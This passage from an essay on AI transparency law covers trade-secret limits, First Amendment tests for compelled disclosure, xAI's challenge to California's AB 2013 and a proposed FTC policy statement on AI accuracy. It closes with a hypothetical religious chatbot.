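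A record can also make detection more likely because it lasts. If a false filing has a 5% chance of being discovered each year, the chance that it is discovered within ten years is 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 40%. But American agencies generally have only five years to seek civil penalties, and the chance of discovery within that time is about 23%. Customers will also have relied on the false statement before it is discovered.

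The argument also depends on the filing being specific enough to be proved false. If the filing says that "human personnel may assist with certain aspects of processing," that will still be true when the former employee comes forward. An overseer could disprove a statement such as "people typed 5% of invoices last quarter," but only if the company was required to keep its logs and the contractor's bills.

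A filing that nobody reads can still help punish a lie that someone discovers by other means. The SEC's case against Presto supports this, since the agency built it partly on claims in five registration statements. But American food labels are evidence against relying on records alone. They are specific, public and legally binding, yet the FDA's random tests in 1994 showed that the possibility of a later penalty had not been enough to make them accurate. Random checks are still needed to discover lies that nobody reports.

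New York's hiring law doesn't produce even this kind of record for employers that post nothing. The city could require every large employer to state each year whether it uses an automated hiring tool and, if it considers the tool exempt, why. An employer could still lie, but a former recruiter could then show that the statement was false. Inspectors would also have a list of employers to check at random.

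## Legal limits on forcing companies to disclose

If a law requires a company to tell customers or the public how its AI system works, the company can object that the information is a trade secret. In the United States, it can also object that forcing it to publish the information violates its freedom of speech.

### Trade secrets

A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice considered how far trade secrets limit the right to an explanation. The case involved a customer who was refused a phone contract after an automated credit assessment. An Austrian court had already found that the credit agency told the customer too little about the assessment. The Vienna city authorities declined to enforce that ruling because they thought the agency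 had said enough, so the customer went back to court.

Under the Court of Justice's ruling, the agency must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data, but it doesn't have to reveal the algorithm. For example, an agency might start everyone at 600 points and subtract 40 for an unpaid bill and 25 for a recent change of address, while the phone company requires 550. A customer with both would score 535 and be refused. The agency could explain that the customer would have passed without the unpaid bill. The customer would then know what to dispute without learning any of the numbers. One explanation reveals very little about the formula, but a competitor that collected thousands might be able to work it out, so the agency's concern has some basis.

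If the agency claims secrecy, a regulator or court must weigh that claim against the customer's right. Under the ruling, a national law can't decide this in advance, as an Austrian provision did by generally refusing access whenever it would endanger a trade secret. Colorado's new act is more generous to companies. It lets the developer, which has the most to hide, make the first decision about whether to withhold a trade secret from a deployer, as long as it admits to withholding something.

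Someone independent should decide whether a fact is a trade secret, because companies can claim secrecy for facts that are merely embarrassing. Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, allegedly told employees that the app's automation rate was a trade secret. If the rate was effectively zero, as prosecutors say, disclosing it would have revealed to investors that Nate couldn't automate shopping, without showing competitors how to do it.

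The share of invoices that people type is a similar fact, since keeping it secret mostly stops customers from leaving. A list of data suppliers is closer to a real trade secret, because a competitor could buy from the same suppliers. The name of a rented model's developer is harder to classify, because hiding it stops competitors from renting the same model but also stops customers from realising that they could rent it themselves.

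### When an American government can compel speech

Under American law, a government regulates a company's speech when it makes the company publish information about its products. A disclosure law therefore has to satisfy the First Amendment, and LawAI notes that whether it does can depend on how strict a test the court applies.

The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). A lawyer had advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees, but didn't mention that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that Ohio could make him mention the costs. Under this test, a government can require "purely factual and uncontroversial" statements about what a business offers if the requirement is justified and not unduly burdensome.

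Courts use a stricter test, from *Central Hudson* (1980), for most other rules on commercial speech. The government must show that the rule directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary. Strict scrutiny, the strictest test, requires a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored law, and few laws pass it.

Courts can refuse to apply the lenient test to a disclosure that is true but too controversial. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court did so for a California law that made clinics opposed to abortion post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost abortions. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (Smith, 2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, ruled against a state law requiring large social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. Those reports would have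 made the companies take positions on disputed political questions. A law requiring a company to report how many invoices its contractors typed should be much easier to defend, because reporting that number doesn't involve taking such a position.

### xAI's challenge to California's AB 2013

AB 2013, California's law on training-data summaries, is the main test of these rules for AI. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued to stop the state from enforcing the law against it. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that xAI wants the courts to apply strict scrutiny. The company also argues that the law is too vague, and that forcing it to reveal trade secrets would amount to taking its property.

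On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal of the federal district court in central California refused to suspend the law while the case continues. The blog post *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* reprints much of the ruling (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help people choose among AI models. For example, someone with medical questions might want to know whether a model was trained on medical data before relying on it. xAI argued that California's real aim was to influence Grok's opinions, but Bernal found nothing in the law's wording to support this.

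Bernal thought AB 2013 might well satisfy the lenient *Zauderer* test, but he applied *Central Hudson* because the Supreme Court has rarely used *Zauderer* outside cases about misleading advertising. He still found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* reports that Bernal accepted that datasets could be trade secrets, but the company's trade-secret claim failed at this stage because it had not identified its own precisely enough.

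The ruling was a narrow win for California. Bernal saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, and wrote that the lawsuit might show that high-level summaries are of little use to consumers. If most summaries are boilerplate like OpenAI's list of broad categories, California will struggle to prove that they directly advance consumers' interests. The state could demand more detail, but that would strengthen the objections that the law exposes trade secrets and asks for more than it needs. The state's lawyers already defend the law partly by arguing that it requires only high-level descriptions.

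The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal of Bernal's ruling on November 18, 2026 and had not published a decision by November 28, according to Popular AI, so AB 2013 remains in force. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The question is hard for California because the law's list of 12 subjects isn't exhaustive. The appeal will decide only whether xAI gets temporary relief, but what the judges say about the right legal test could affect other disclosure laws.

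California's supporters include some free-speech advocates. The Knight First Amendment Institute argues in its brief that governments should have considerable freedom to require accurate, useful information about commercial products (*Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built*). In another brief, a coalition of 28 scholars and civil society groups led by Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology compares the summaries to ingredient labels and asks for the lenient test (S.T.O.P.'s *xAI LLC v. Bonta*, 2026). The comparison is good but not perfect, because a biscuit maker can list sugar and butter without revealing its recipe, whereas xAI argues that even a partial list of its sources would show competitors which data to collect.

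### The FTC's reasoning about accuracy

None of the AI disclosure laws would require the invoice company to tell its customers that it steers their payment advice to earn a commission from a lender. The FTC's proposed policy statement of July 1, 2026 could narrow this gap without a new law, because it would treat failing to disclose some objectives as deception.

The FTC argues that AI companies have told the public, openly or by implication, that their systems aim for the best output that technology and resources allow. It cites marketing by OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, including the phrases "Meet your thinking partner" and "truth-seeking AI companion".

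The FTC concludes from this that users reasonably expect truthful and accurate answers. If a company steers its system toward an objective users wouldn't expect and doesn't tell them, it is therefore likely to deceive them. The company's motive doesn't matter, but the steering has to be part of the design, so the theory doesn't cover hallucinations that result from the technology's limits.

Disclosure can prevent the deception by changing what users expect. The FTC wants it to be "persistent and prominent", so a sentence deep in the terms of service wouldn't be enough.

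The proposal also aims to override certain state laws. Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed on December 11, 2025, directed the FTC to explain how the ban on deception applies when a state requires companies to alter an AI model's truthful outputs. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026) connects this to the administration's wish to replace state AI rules with a national framework. In its press release, the FTC cites Colorado's AI act as a law that seems to force companies to serve the state's ideological objectives. The agency argues that federal law overrides such laws where they conflict with it.

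But Colorado had repealed the rules at issue before the FTC published its proposal, according to *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026). The original act's duty to prevent discrimination might have led some companies to adjust their systems' outputs, but the replacement dropped that duty. The FTC mentions the revision, but it is hard to see which outputs the new version would make a company change.

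The FTC does not appear to have finalized its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) by early December. The Federal Register still listed it as a proposal on August 31, a month after the comment period closed. Even a final statement would only describe how the FTC intends to apply the law, so the agency would still have to prove deception in each case.

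### Objections to the proposal

The most detailed criticism comes from Bilal Sayyed, who ran the FTC's policy planning office from 2018 to 2021. In *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* (2026), he argues that the proposal departs from the FTC's own 1983 statement on deception.

Sayyed first objects to the claim that companies have promised the best possible output. He considers slogans such as "Like an expert in your pocket" to be puffery. If the FTC thinks customers see a specific promise in them, he argues, it should prove this for each company with surveys or similar evidence. Fentonmiller (2026), in *Keith Fentonmiller's Techdirt Profile*, similarly complains that the proposal does not identify one false advertisement or deceived consumer.

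There is also little evidence about what users expect. The FTC cites a report that people accept AI answers without checking them more than 90% of the time. Sayyed points out that this may show that people rely on the answers, but it doesn't show what they think the developer trained the system to do. They might expect it to balance accuracy against safety, legality and politeness. The FTC accepts that AI systems pursue several objectives at once and that users often expect this, but it doesn't give a clear way to tell which objectives companies must disclose.

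Another objection is that "accuracy" has no fixed meaning for a chatbot. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and two other advocacy groups make this argument in *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF, 2026). Accuracy is clear enough for a system that diagnoses diseases, because doctors can establish the right answers. Individual facts in a chatbot's reply can also be right or wrong. But the chatbot as a whole can't be compared with a neutral version, because developers must choose which kinds of answer to encourage to make any language model useful. Sayyed adds that nobody can measure the accuracy of advice about a marriage.

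Consumer and civil rights groups reject the assumption that correcting a system's bias makes it less accurate. NCLC's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* says the assumption contradicts more than a decade of research. Suppose 50 of 100 female applicants would do a job well, but managers have historically recognised only 30 of them. Software that copies the managers perfectly will reject 20 good applicants. If the developer corrects it to find those 20, it will match its training data less closely but predict job performance better. A different correction, such as forcing equal selection rates for groups whose qualifications really differ, could make the predictions worse. The effect of a correction on accuracy therefore needs to be tested, and the FTC shouldn't presume the answer. *AI Policy Statement, Matter No. P264200* (2026), from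 the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law and eight other civil rights groups, also asks the FTC to withdraw the proposal.

The critics' most serious charge is that the FTC applies its principle selectively. It lists "equity" and correcting "historical injustices" among its examples of improper objectives, while a footnote exempts cybersecurity limits and refusals to produce content that the First Amendment doesn't protect. A chatbot that refuses a question for safety reasons also steers the user away from what they wanted. Sayyed argues that the FTC should require disclosure of both kinds of steering or of neither, unless it has evidence that users expect only one. He also notes that the FTC's main evidence that companies secretly distort facts is one news story about an Anthropic employee's remarks.

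Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF argue that this selectivity makes the proposal unconstitutional viewpoint discrimination. They compare it to a federal agency telling newspapers to either stop slanting their reporting or print a permanent disclaimer. They warn that a later administration could use the same power against what chatbots say about vaccines or climate science.

Requiring disclosure wouldn't necessarily solve the constitutional problem. A statement that a chatbot "gives priority to avoiding stereotypes" might be factual enough for the *Zauderer* test, but requiring a company to say that its chatbot "puts ideology before truth" would force the company to take the government's side of an argument.

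Disclosure, however, weakens the FTC's case for overriding state laws. Sayyed argues that if disclosure prevents deception, as the FTC reasons, a company can comply with both federal and state law by adjusting its system as the state requires and telling users that it did so. That removes most of the conflict the FTC needs to override state law. Sayyed also argues that a nonbinding policy statement can't override state law.

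### The best defence of the proposal

The FTC's basic principle is sound even if many of its examples are not. People can't see a system's objective from its answers, so a company can profit from an aim that customers would object to if they knew about it. Sayyed agrees that this is a problem for consumers. FTC staff applied the same principle in 2002, when they told search engines to distinguish paid results from ordinary ones because users would otherwise assume that relevance alone had determined the order.

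The newspaper comparison is also less convincing for commercial steering. If an invoice service claims to recommend payments that save customers money, but its engineers tuned it to increase a lender's commissions, the FTC can compare the claim with the engineers' instructions without deciding which opinions are true. Sayyed recommends limiting the theory to facts that can be checked this way, such as whether a system followed a stated constraint or consulted the sources its maker named.

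In that form, the proposal would give companies a reason to disclose their objectives, or at least to write them down. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* already advises companies to consider whether their internal documents identify competing objectives and whether their public statements match them. An inspector could later use those documents as evidence. But a company that made no claim about its advice could still argue that customers had no particular expectation. The proposal therefore would not replace a law requiring every seller of such advice to disclose its commissions.

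### A chatbot with a religious outlook

Suppose a company sells a chatbot with the promise "answers from a Catholic perspective" on every screen. The company deliberately steers the answers, but customers know this and probably bought the chatbot for that reason. Under the FTC's reasoning, the company does not deceive a user when the chatbot advises against divorce, even though a general-purpose chatbot might have given different advice.

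A chatbot's label gives users less warning about its answers to factual questions. Suppose a user asks a Catholic chatbot how often the contraceptive pill fails, and it replies that 30 in 100 women on the pill become pregnant each year, when the usual estimate is about seven. A user who chose a Catholic chatbot would expect moral objections to contraception, but not a false number. The FTC would have a good case if the company trained the chatbot to exaggerate the figure, but its theory wouldn't apply if the chatbot made a mistake, so the agency would need the training records to tell which had happened.

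If a user asks whether purgatory exists, the FTC has no way to decide which answer is accurate and shouldn't try. There is also a problem with the proposal's idea of a normal chatbot. A general-purpose chatbot might reply that Catholics believe in purgatory and many other people don't. Most users would probably consider that neutral, but a devout user might think the developer had steered the chatbot toward a secular outlook without saying so. If only the Catholic company has to label its product, the government is in effect treating the secular outlook as the accurate one.

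Some users may also never see the label. A school might build the Catholic chatbot into a homework app under the school's own name and leave the label out. The developer has been honest with the school, but the students don't know why their history answers lean a certain way. The school's app would be misleading under the FTC's reasoning. But the FTC has limited power over nonprofit schools, so it might be able to act only if a business ran the app.

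Finally, suppose the company has a hidden agreement to earn commissions on a publisher's prayer books and trains the chatbot to recommend them. Users wouldn't learn this from the Catholic label. The FTC could prove its case from the contract and the training instructions, without taking a position on Catholic teaching.
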